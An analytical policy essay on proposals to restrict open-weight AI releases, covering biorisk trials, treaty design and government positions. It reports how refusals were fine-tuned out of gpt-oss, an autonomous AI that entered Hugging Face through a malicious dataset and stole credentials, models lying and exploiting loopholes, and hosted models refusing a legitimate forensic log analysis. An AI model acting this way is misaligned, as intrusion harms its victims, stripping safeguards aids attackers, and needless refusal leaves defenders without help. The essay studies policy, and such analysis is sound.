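The worry about misuse is that AI could give skill to people who already have a motive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this argument in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. He thinks there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if killing millions became easy, one of them would eventually do it. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), several specialists fear that AI could make it easier to carry out attacks like the one in Tokyo in 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people by releasing nerve gas on commuter trains.

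In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

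In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95 percent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. On 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

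The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the American research institute RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. This suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. That matters for predicting what newer models will do, because developers can probably correct bad advice more easily than they can improve a beginner's lab technique.

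The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. Open models trail closed ones by months, so the trial also gives a rough idea of how much the open models of 2026 could help a beginner. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists or future models. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models had already raised the danger. They want tests of how well a model can guide someone through the key elements of a successful project.

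Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is one small step toward a biological attack. The attacker still has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She adds that researchers find it very hard to test the risk across all these steps.

Advocates can reply that governments cannot wait for a complete test, since no evaluation can yet certify a model as safe. Zhang cites Anthropic, which said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If a company with full access to its own model can't rule this out, a regulator probably can't either. But this reply would justify withholding almost any strong model, so it supports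 caution about future models without showing where the threshold should be.

The argument about superintelligence rests on less direct evidence. Scher and colleagues argue that training sets billions of weights automatically, so no engineer can give a model a particular goal by editing them. They note that companies can't yet solve easier problems, such as stopping models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Some independent experts give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI systems beginning to do AI research themselves. If that happened, far more capable systems could follow within months or a few years.

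A critic could accept all of this and still object that it is a reason not to *build* such systems, since a superintelligence would be just as dangerous on its developer's own computers. Publication does add to the danger, because every group that downloads a strong model can continue training it, and a few companies could no longer stop the work by agreeing among themselves. Still, a ban on release would only supplement a ban on training.

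### How well safeguards survive release

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the most dangerous version that an outsider could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained the model further to stop it refusing requests and to improve its abilities in biology and hacking. Afterwards it refused almost no unsafe requests, and its general abilities remained intact.

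OpenAI had also roughly halved the biology material from several sources in the original training data. This seems to have made little difference, because the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction.

OpenAI's experiment supports the claim that safeguards fail after release. The company published the weights anyway because it judged that even the altered model was not dangerous enough to justify withholding them. The altered model did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" level, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High"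 in biology, chemistry or hacking.

The safeguards were also easy to remove in newer tests. Guerra's team at RAND evaluated several open models, found them quite comparable in ability to leading models, and describes removing their safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost". Some models, such as Kimi K3, don't even need altering. Few developers check what an attacker could do with their models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation standards the paper proposes, and most met none.

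Defenders of open weights can object that hosted safeguards fail too. The US export order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed reports that someone had bypassed Fable's protections on hacking tasks. According to the Irish Times, University of Cambridge research found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, including to design explosive devices. Most of these are hosted services whose owners prohibit terrorist use.

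A company that hosts its model can at least notice misuse and act on it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of a model with published weights would not have seen this misuse. The protection is limited, though, because Anthropic caught the accounts only after they had used the model.

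Safeguards that an expert can remove may still stop people who wouldn't bother to try. Commey assumes, for illustration, that they deter 62 percent of casual misuse and make defenders 13 percent less effective. The premise therefore holds for determined attackers but is too strong for casual ones. Tamper-resistant safeguards would weaken it further, though Guerra doubts whether developers will ever achieve them.

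### Marginal risk and who has to wait

Whether withholding a model protects anyone depends on its marginal risk, the harm its release would add. Measuring that risk requires choosing what to compare the model with. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement. Wallace and colleagues compared their altered version of gpt-oss with other AI models. On four outside biology tests, it scored about three to five points higher on average than DeepSeek's R1, an open model, and about the same as o3. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss added minimal risk. They had not given the other open models the same extra training, so the real difference was probably smaller.

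A third comparison would be with what an attacker could get by stealing a closed model's weights or misusing hosted access. Zhang warns that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. A developer that wants to publish has an incentive to choose the baseline that makes its model look least novel.

The answer also depends on whose abilities the evaluator measures, as Commey's model shows. If a group finds substitutes for a withheld AI model at a rate λ, the probability that it has found one by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). After one year, Commey's assumed rates give about 0.61 for sophisticated attackers and 0.50 for ordinary defenders. Publishing the weights would raise both probabilities to 1, a gain of about 0.39 for the attackers and 0.50 for the defenders.

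| Group | Substitutes found per year (λ) | Chance of a substitute within a year | Gain from immediate release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Casual misusers | About 0 | About 0 | About 1 |

Under these assumptions, release helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers, which is the opposite of what the premise claims. But the result is sensitive to the assumptions. When Commey also assumes that the AI model is somewhat more useful to attackers (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), attackers gain 0.43 after a year and defenders gain 0.47, but attackers are ahead for about the first seven months. In another of his examples, defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers do, and release gives attackers about 3.7 times as much new ability as it gives defenders.

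Withholding weights would deny casual misusers almost everything they gain from a release, because they would rarely find a substitute on their own. An advocate of a limit can therefore drop the claim about sophisticated attackers and argue that withholding is worthwhile because it stops casual ones. RAND (2026) partly supports this argument in the case of biological attacks. It reports that cutting off access to information and materials may disrupt a lone individual with few resources, while governments are more likely to discourage a well-funded group or a state by raising its costs or its chances of getting caught.

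Commey then compares four policies, scoring each by its benefits minus its harms. The baseline scores are all negative, so the best policy is the one closest to zero. He also runs the comparison for 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations in which it is best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted or restricted access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
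| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Each policy is best in some combinations of values. Restricted access is best in only 2.5 percent of combinations when casual misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2 percent when it is in the highest quarter. These percentages are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges himself. When he widened them, the share of combinations in which restricted access is best rose to 32.3 percent, and when he narrowed them, it fell to 7.7 percent.

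He chose the rates for illustration and lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute. The model also takes the cost of a catastrophe as an input. Someone who accepts Scher and colleagues' estimate of the danger could enter a cost large enough to make restricted access the best policy almost everywhere, while someone who considers catastrophe very unlikely would usually get the opposite answer. The model can help two people find where they disagree, but it can't show which of them is right.

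Advocates can also question whether defenders make good use of what they gain. Zhang points out that a hacker needs only one successful exploit, whereas defenders have to protect against every possible one. Defenders can't fully trust current AI tools in the systems that attackers are most likely to target. An early poll of experts suggested that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

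### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. To find out what the AI had done, the company had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

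Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models whose safeguards interfered. Hugging Face then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, though it says such work would normally take days. The attack data and the credentials in it didn't have to leave the company.

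Opponents of restrictions quickly cited the case. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told her that open source is the fastest way to give every defender the capabilities attackers already have. His company's own report was more cautious, saying that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised organisations to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack.

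The incident is good evidence that withholding weights can hurt defenders, but it is a single case. Commey notes that nobody has estimated how much GLM-5.2 contributed or how often hosted models refuse such work. A ban on publishing weights would not have stopped the break-in, because the attacker was not an open model. OpenAI (2026) linked the break-in to an evaluation of its own models, and Commey attributes it mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. A ban on large training runs might have stopped OpenAI from building that model.

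A treaty that exempted existing models would have left GLM-5.2 available to Hugging Face. Defenders would have a problem later if closed developers kept improving their private models while open ones stopped improving. Commey suggests two ways to help defenders without publishing weights. A trusted organisation could keep a vetted model on its own computers, or a hosted provider could offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity it had checked. Hospitals and power companies could arrange this in advance, but a small business probably wouldn't think of it until after an attack.

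### How many countries would be enough

The case for acting internationally starts from the premise that a single country can gain little alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Commey notes that American chip controls can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

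Six months could still be useful if defenders prepared during that time. Commey's formula for a head start gives the chance that selected defenders have put an AI model to use before attackers find a substitute. He assumes the defenders need about five months on average. With his baseline rates, the chance is about 60 percent for a six-month head start and about 72 percent for 1.72 years, the optimal length in his model. A national limit could therefore help in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time to find and patch flaws. It would help less in biology, because RAND expects some of the safeguards to take years to build. It would contribute little to the much longer halt MIRI's researchers want.

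An agreement between only the United States and China would last longer, but Scher and colleagues expect that without enforcement elsewhere the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. They think the two countries could persuade nearly everyone else to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing sanctions where necessary. But they acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

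Whether a treaty among the leading states is enough depends heavily on the threshold. A treaty that restricted only models as strong as today's best would need few members at first, though it would probably need the European Union because of Mistral. Many countries could afford a training run at the far lower MIRI limit, so a treaty with that threshold would also require the leading states to control the chip supply or bring in almost every country.

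An international limit would also change how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes. In Commey's model, a group's rate of finding them is the sum of the rates for separate routes, such as theft, distillation and foreign releases. If, for illustration, foreign releases added 0.5 a year to each group's rate and a treaty ended them, the attackers' rate would fall to 0.45 and the defenders' to 0.20. The attackers' chance of finding a substitute within a year would drop from 61 to 36 percent, a real gain over a national limit. But the defenders' chance would drop from 50 to 18 percent, and their average wait would rise to five years, compared with 2.2 for the attackers. An effective treaty would therefore make it more important to give defenders some other form of access.

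A treaty would not delay a hostile state that stayed outside it and already had an equivalent model. Commey shows that in that case, withholding the weights is justified only if the casual misuse and lasting damage it prevents outweigh what defenders lose. The more capable the countries outside the treaty are, the more the case for it depends on stopping casual misuse.

Even if all four premises are true, a limit on weights might not be the best response. Guerra wants managed access for vetted researchers instead of "blanket prohibitions". RAND's plan against AI-assisted biological attacks has nine measures, and only three of them restrict information and AI tools. The others include screening people who order biological materials, detecting outbreaks early and tracing attacks to their source. Many of these would work whichever model an attacker used and wherever its developer was based.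 But RAND finds that several of the nine measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone, so this alternative needs international cooperation as well. And because the plan is aimed at biological attacks, most of it would do nothing about superintelligence.

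## Objections from open-source developers and researchers

Most companies that publish open models, and many that only use them, want governments to leave the release of weights alone. They set out their case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers dated 24 July and hosted by Microsoft. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition, and the debut of Kimi K3 prompted it.

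By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter, and Microsoft has since stopped adding names. The signatories include chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel, developers such as Meta, Amazon and Mistral, and non-profits such as Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI, a research group that has published its own language models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend although they offer mostly closed models. OpenAI's name is on the list, although The Next Web later described it as absent. Anthropic did not sign. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not sign either, so the letter does not represent the developers a treaty would constrain most.

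The signatories want the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but say prohibition is the wrong response. The word "premature" leaves room for a later limit, though they don't say what evidence would justify one. They also warn that restrictions could drive innovation overseas. That is a good argument against a purely American ban, but the treaty drafters agree, which is why they want an international one.

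### Power in a few hands

The signatories argue that without open models a few providers would control a critical technology, and a failure at any one of them would affect everyone who depended on it. Similarly, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told TIME in 2023 that the biggest risk was having power and understanding "concentrated in the hands of a few". In *Mozilla President*, Surman (2026) of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, puts his hopes in an open-source "rebel alliance" against the largest technology companies.

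Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, joined the objectors in August 2026 with a 14-page essay that, Reuters reported, rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only extreme concentration is safe. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, point out that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. That model, Muse Spark 1.1, was closed at the time.

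The objection is strongest against a ban that covers only the publication of weights, like the one Gladstone AI reportedly proposed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could keep training stronger models and selling access to them, while companies that compete by giving weights away would have to stop releasing them.

Scher and colleagues reply that the current course would concentrate power far more than their proposal would. They expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. Their proposed training limit would stop closed companies as well as open ones. This is a good answer for anyone who thinks superintelligence may come soon. Open weights would do little to prevent such a monopoly, because open models trail closed ones by months, and a few months could be decisive once AI is speeding up its own development.

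The draft does less to address ordinary commercial worries. It exempts existing models, so the companies with the best closed models when it took effect could keep selling access to them, but nobody could lawfully train a rival above the limit. A lead that competitors might have closed within a year could last for decades.

The reply also leaves the two governments in charge. The United States and China would appoint the head of the technical body, pay for its regular budget and hold a veto over its decisions. Other countries could attend the council's deliberations only by invitation. A medium-sized training run at Mistral in Paris would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, even though American and Chinese companies are its main competitors. Scher and colleagues argue that a smaller council can change the rules faster, and say it could expand. They also list "some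 pathways for authoritarian risk" among the costs of their plan. Speed is a fair reason for a small council, but French developers would still have no say over the rules. A larger council with weighted voting would answer the complaint better, though it would respond more slowly to a sudden advance.

Open weights, however, spread the use of AI more than its production. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face observes in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* that people often lack the resources to run the open models they can download. Training one costs far more. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that open-source software runs on donated labour, whereas training a model also needs expensive hardware and energy. He adds that if Chinese laboratories did distil American models, closed companies have paid part of that cost. Even without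 a treaty, therefore, only a few companies could train the strongest open models, and some of them might depend on Chinese industrial policy.

### Outside scrutiny and safety research

Published weights let outsiders study what happens inside a model, which hosted access normally doesn't allow. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own. EleutherAI gave a similar reason for publishing its early models. PulseAugur's *Why Release a Large Language Model?* summarises EleutherAI's argument that important safety research needs access to the model itself, that the models of that time could not end the world, and that well-funded groups could build their own anyway.

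EleutherAI's position was less absolute than this may suggest. Conjecture, a company that grew out of the group, wrote that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything and had always weighed each publication. EleutherAI's later research tries to make releases safer. Its Deep Ignorance project filtered more than 400 million documents to remove material on biological risks before training, according to PulseAugur's *EleutherAI filters pretraining data to build tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight AI*. The idea is that an attacker can easily remove a model's refusals but would have to train it on the missing material. OpenAI's lighter filtering of the training data for gpt-oss-120b seems to have made little difference, so how thoroughly the data is filtered may matter a great deal.

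The MIRI draft would leave every published model available for study, and the technical body could authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations. Because nobody could train much stronger models, the models outsiders could study would remain close to the best in use. In this respect, a general halt is easier on researchers than a ban on publication alone, which would let companies keep improving their private models while academics studied ageing public ones.

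Özcan and colleagues propose giving vetted researchers access to restricted models. This would preserve much of the research, but a developer that chose the researchers could exclude its critics. An independent panel that had to give reasons for refusing applicants could preserve most of the scrutiny. Unexpected discoveries by people without credentials would be harder to preserve, and nobody knows how much safety research depends on such discoveries.

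### Cheap access, ownership and low limits

Many users value open models for practical reasons. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says they are important for analysing sensitive data, regulated work and authorised cybersecurity tests. Mozilla describes its strategy as "Owners, not renters". Open models can also be cheap, because any company with suitable servers can host them and competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. The Manhattan Institute reports that by April 2026 Chinese laboratories, which compete largely through open models, accounted for more than 45 percent of weekly traffic on OpenRouter.

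Under the MIRI draft, a hospital that used GLM-5.3 to summarise records could keep doing so, and companies that host the model could keep hosting it. This answers most complaints about losing existing models, but it does less for a startup waiting for a better or cheaper one. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up some of the benefits of future AI.

How much a ban would give up depends on its threshold. In August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a PC with one graphics card, according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026). If Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what it used for Llama 3 in 2024, and every parameter took part in each calculation, then at six operations per parameter for each token the run took 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost three times the MIRI limit. To stay within the limit, Meta would have had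 to train on no more than about 5.6 trillion tokens.

A developer could reasonably object to a limit that blocked Muse Glimmer and still accept one that blocked a model able to guide someone through making a virus. A capability threshold would separate the two cases much better than the 10²⁴ FLOP limit does. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because they can't predict where the danger begins, so the strength of their reply depends on how much weight a government gives that uncertainty. Someone who worries only about weapons and hacking has little reason to set the limit so low.

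### Acting before the evidence is in

The letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Academic researchers gave this view its theoretical basis. According to ComplexDiscovery, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues from Stanford and Princeton asked policymakers in December 2023 to judge an open release by its marginal risk (the risk it adds beyond existing technology), and also said that open models limit market concentration. A 2024 report from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, applied the idea by proposing to monitor models before deciding whether to act. Closed models are ahead, so testing them shows what open ones will soon be able to do. The agency advised against restricting weights at that time but kept the option for later, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*.

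Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reaches a similar conclusion, although Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, worries about superintelligence. He thinks a ban on open weights can wait. He argues that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly once one starts, so campaigners should demand early action only where waiting would be too late. He thinks superintelligence meets that test, because it would hide its plans until it could win, but hacking doesn't, because criminals would cause billions of dollars in damage and governments would then step in. He expects biological attacks to follow the same course as hacking, since AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and a small attack would come first. He admits that because attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, there might be no small attack first.

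Another weakness in Alexander's argument is that a ban passed after the first attack would stop the next model, but the one the attacker used would still be on thousands of computers, and people could go on improving it. Scher and colleagues argue that even if defenders could eventually secure all critical computer systems, attackers may have capable AI before that work is finished. In biology, they doubt that defence would ever catch up.

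Timing is also a problem for NTIA's plan. If closed models give four to seven months of warning, as AISI's cyber tests suggest, a single government might pass an emergency rule in that time. A treaty would take far longer; the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START on and off for nine years before signing it. States that wanted to monitor models before restricting them would therefore have to agree in advance on the tests and on what would happen if a model failed. Such a treaty would have a high threshold, which many who call limits premature might accept.

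A limit could also become permanent. Scher and colleagues want theirs to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest conditions for ending it, including a research field with years of success in aligning AI, agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation. That last condition suggests controls on weights could outlast the halt on training. Lifting the restrictions would also require the council's consensus, so either the United States or China could keep them in place.

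Yearly cuts in the FLOP threshold might only keep pace with algorithmic progress, but developers would have a stronger complaint if officials cut it faster. An expiry date would help, since supporters would have to win the argument again to renew the ban. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. An expiry date also doesn't guarantee that a ban will end. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

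### Who profits from a limit

Some open-weight supporters suspect that closed developers want a ban to protect their business, and they accuse Anthropic in particular. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement for the company in late July 2026 that it had "never advocated for a ban". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also opposed barring American businesses from using Chinese models, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He said such a rule would shield American AI companies from competition.

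Amodei does support other measures that would help Anthropic commercially, including tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable open and closed models. Alexander finds the statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If models that failed the tests could not be released, Amodei's policy would amount to a ban on publishing them. Open models might fail more often because their safeguards can be removed.

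Amodei disputes the letter's claims that open models make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to roll out. This is an argument about evidence, and its merit doesn't depend on Anthropic's commercial interests.

Supporters of open weights also have commercial interests. Artzi notes that Nvidia gains when many firms train and run models and none is big enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Patience sees Meta's open releases as a way to distribute its AI on hardware it doesn't control. Meta has also changed its position. It withheld the weights of Muse Spark earlier in 2026, citing safety, and later promised to open a version of it, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models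 as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*.

The charge of self-interest is weak against the treaty drafters, because MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI don't sell models and their proposals would also restrict Anthropic and OpenAI. Alexander says most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral on open weights, and that those whose plans would rule out open models describe this as collateral damage. The effect on competition matters more than the motive, because a licensing scheme that only large companies could afford would help them whoever wrote it. The drafters would therefore need to keep compliance costs low for small developers.

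### Counter-proposals

Delangue wants governments to regulate what people do with a model and leave the weights alone. "We don't regulate steel, we crash-test cars," he wrote in a post described in The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. He compares weights to steel, hosted services to engines and parts, and finished applications to cars. A rule on weights, he argues, would stop a laboratory from adapting a model to rare diseases or a startup from serving a neglected language. Governments could instead hold the host and the application's owner responsible, and he wants companies to disclose any cyberattack by their AI agents. This works for a hiring tool, whose owner has to obey employment law, but does little about a criminal who runs the weights privately and offers no product. States also control some raw materials because of what people can make from them, including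 certain ingredients of chemical weapons. Delangue's objection applies to any limit on weights, however high, while some other critics object mainly to a low or early one.

A waiting period would give defenders a new model before the public gets it. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that an American executive order of June 2026 describes voluntary early access for the government, up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Thirty days is probably too short. On Commey's assumptions about how quickly each side puts a model to use, it would give defenders about an 18 percent chance of being ready before attackers, compared with about 60 percent for six months. But a six-month wait could roughly double how far open models lag behind closed ones, so developers would feel it as a real restriction. An international waiting period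 would at least impose the same delay on competitors in every member country.

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers that would have a similar effect, with access depending on a model's measured risk instead of a date. Tiers would also address the complaint about low limits, because most models would remain freely available. They would not satisfy people who object to any restriction on weights. They would also need an international standard to stop developers from choosing the most lenient country.

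The Manhattan Institute proposes exempting American laboratories from competition law in return for regular, independently evaluated open releases. This would let developers plan ahead, whereas American releases are currently voluntary and irregular. The models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, without threatening the laboratories' intellectual property. The institute thinks some models could meet all these conditions, though the range may be narrow.

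The range may also shrink, because each strong Chinese release raises the level an American model must reach, while the danger line stays roughly where it is. If Chinese models crossed the line, American laboratories would have nothing both competitive and safe to publish. A treaty with China could prevent this by holding both countries below the same line, so the trade and a high international threshold could work together. The MIRI draft would make the trade pointless, because it would stop the new training that future releases require.

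Hedlin would rather have the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers of open models that meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Under his plan, agencies would also prefer secure American open models when they buy AI, and closed companies would sell open developers the right to distil their models. None of this would stop another developer from releasing a dangerous model. But Hedlin thinks it would make an agreement with China easier, because both countries would have strong open models to restrict. He argues that if the United States proposed limits on open weights without having any frontier open models of its own, Beijing could see the proposal as a pretext for holding back Chinese companies.

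## Where governments stand

The official policies of the United States, China and the European Union do not endorse an international ban on releasing model weights. American policy encourages companies to publish them. China promotes its open models abroad, but in October 2026 it drafted a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of its strongest ones. The EU regulates powerful open models without forbidding them. The 22 leaders who called for control of frontier AI in September 2026 asked for tests and common standards but did not propose a ban.

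### China's open models and its draft licence rule

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, supports cross-border open-source communities and the sharing of non-sensitive technical resources. It also calls for compliance systems and safety guidelines for open-source projects and suggests sorting AI risks into tiers, but it doesn't recommend that developers keep models in the highest tier private.

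At the same time, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international AI organisation. In June 2026 China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join it, according to Stan's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will be based. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes WAICO as a way to spread Chinese AI abroad, and open-weight models as what China offers through it. WAICO is therefore unlikely to sponsor a ban on releasing weights, though the article adds that an institution that can distribute a resource can also restrict its supply.

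Open weights have served China well. The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* quotes a US congressional commission's finding that the open ecosystem lets China innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of computing power. Companies could also send models abroad without an export licence, and foreign users came to rely on them. Beijing seems to care less about superintelligence. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence. If he is right, China would lose much more by agreeing not to publish strong models than by promising not to build superintelligence.

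The reports that the Commerce Ministry was discussing controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai were well founded. On 16 October 2026, the ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of restricted exports. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites Associated Press and Reuters accounts of the draft.

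ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out how the draft, from the ministry known in English as MOFCOM, treats large models. A company would need a licence to export a covered model's weights, its source code or the technology for training it. The draft covers a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- It took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
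- It ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations of its performance, use, safety, training efficiency or other qualities.

The first condition would not cover any Chinese model released by 20 October, since Epoch AI estimates that the largest took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models meet the second, including Kimi K3, but ChinaTalk points out that a laboratory could avoid it by building a slightly smaller model. The third is the broadest, because a high place on a single narrow ranking might be enough. It is also an odd measure of danger, because a top ten always contains ten models, however harmless, and a dangerous Chinese model would not be covered if American models filled every place.

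The draft treats other ways of exporting a model quite differently:

| Export | Treatment in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Selling access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls in general |
| Weights or research that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Open-source development involving a covered model | Automatic licence on registration, according to the ministry |
| Running a covered model abroad on the company's own servers | Counts as an export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
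| Giving a foreign customer a covered model's weights | Licence |
| A model trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | Prohibited |
| AI that writes malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure | Prohibited above set thresholds |

The draft controls the model file and leaves hosted access mostly free, as a release ban would. The automatic licence could make the rule much weaker than a ban. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry promised to let exports involving open-source development proceed once a company has registered them. If so, the rule would amount to a register of strong open releases. Officials could still turn it into a barrier by ending automatic approval, and they would already know which companies had registered.

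If Chinese officials decided that the ban on malicious-code technology covered a general model with enough hacking skill, the country would have a capability threshold above which publication was forbidden, which no other major government has. That would be a broad reading, because the ban seems to describe specialised tools. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes it as covering technologies that generate malicious code and help it evade detection.

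Public comments closed on 15 November, and five days later Akin still described the scope of the controls as unsettled. But since 16 October exporters have had to register any export of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a briefing by the Chinese law firm JT&N, says that licensing weights for use abroad requires registration. It warns companies not to treat the promised automatic licences as exemptions yet. It is less clear whether publishing weights for anyone to download also requires registration. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases.

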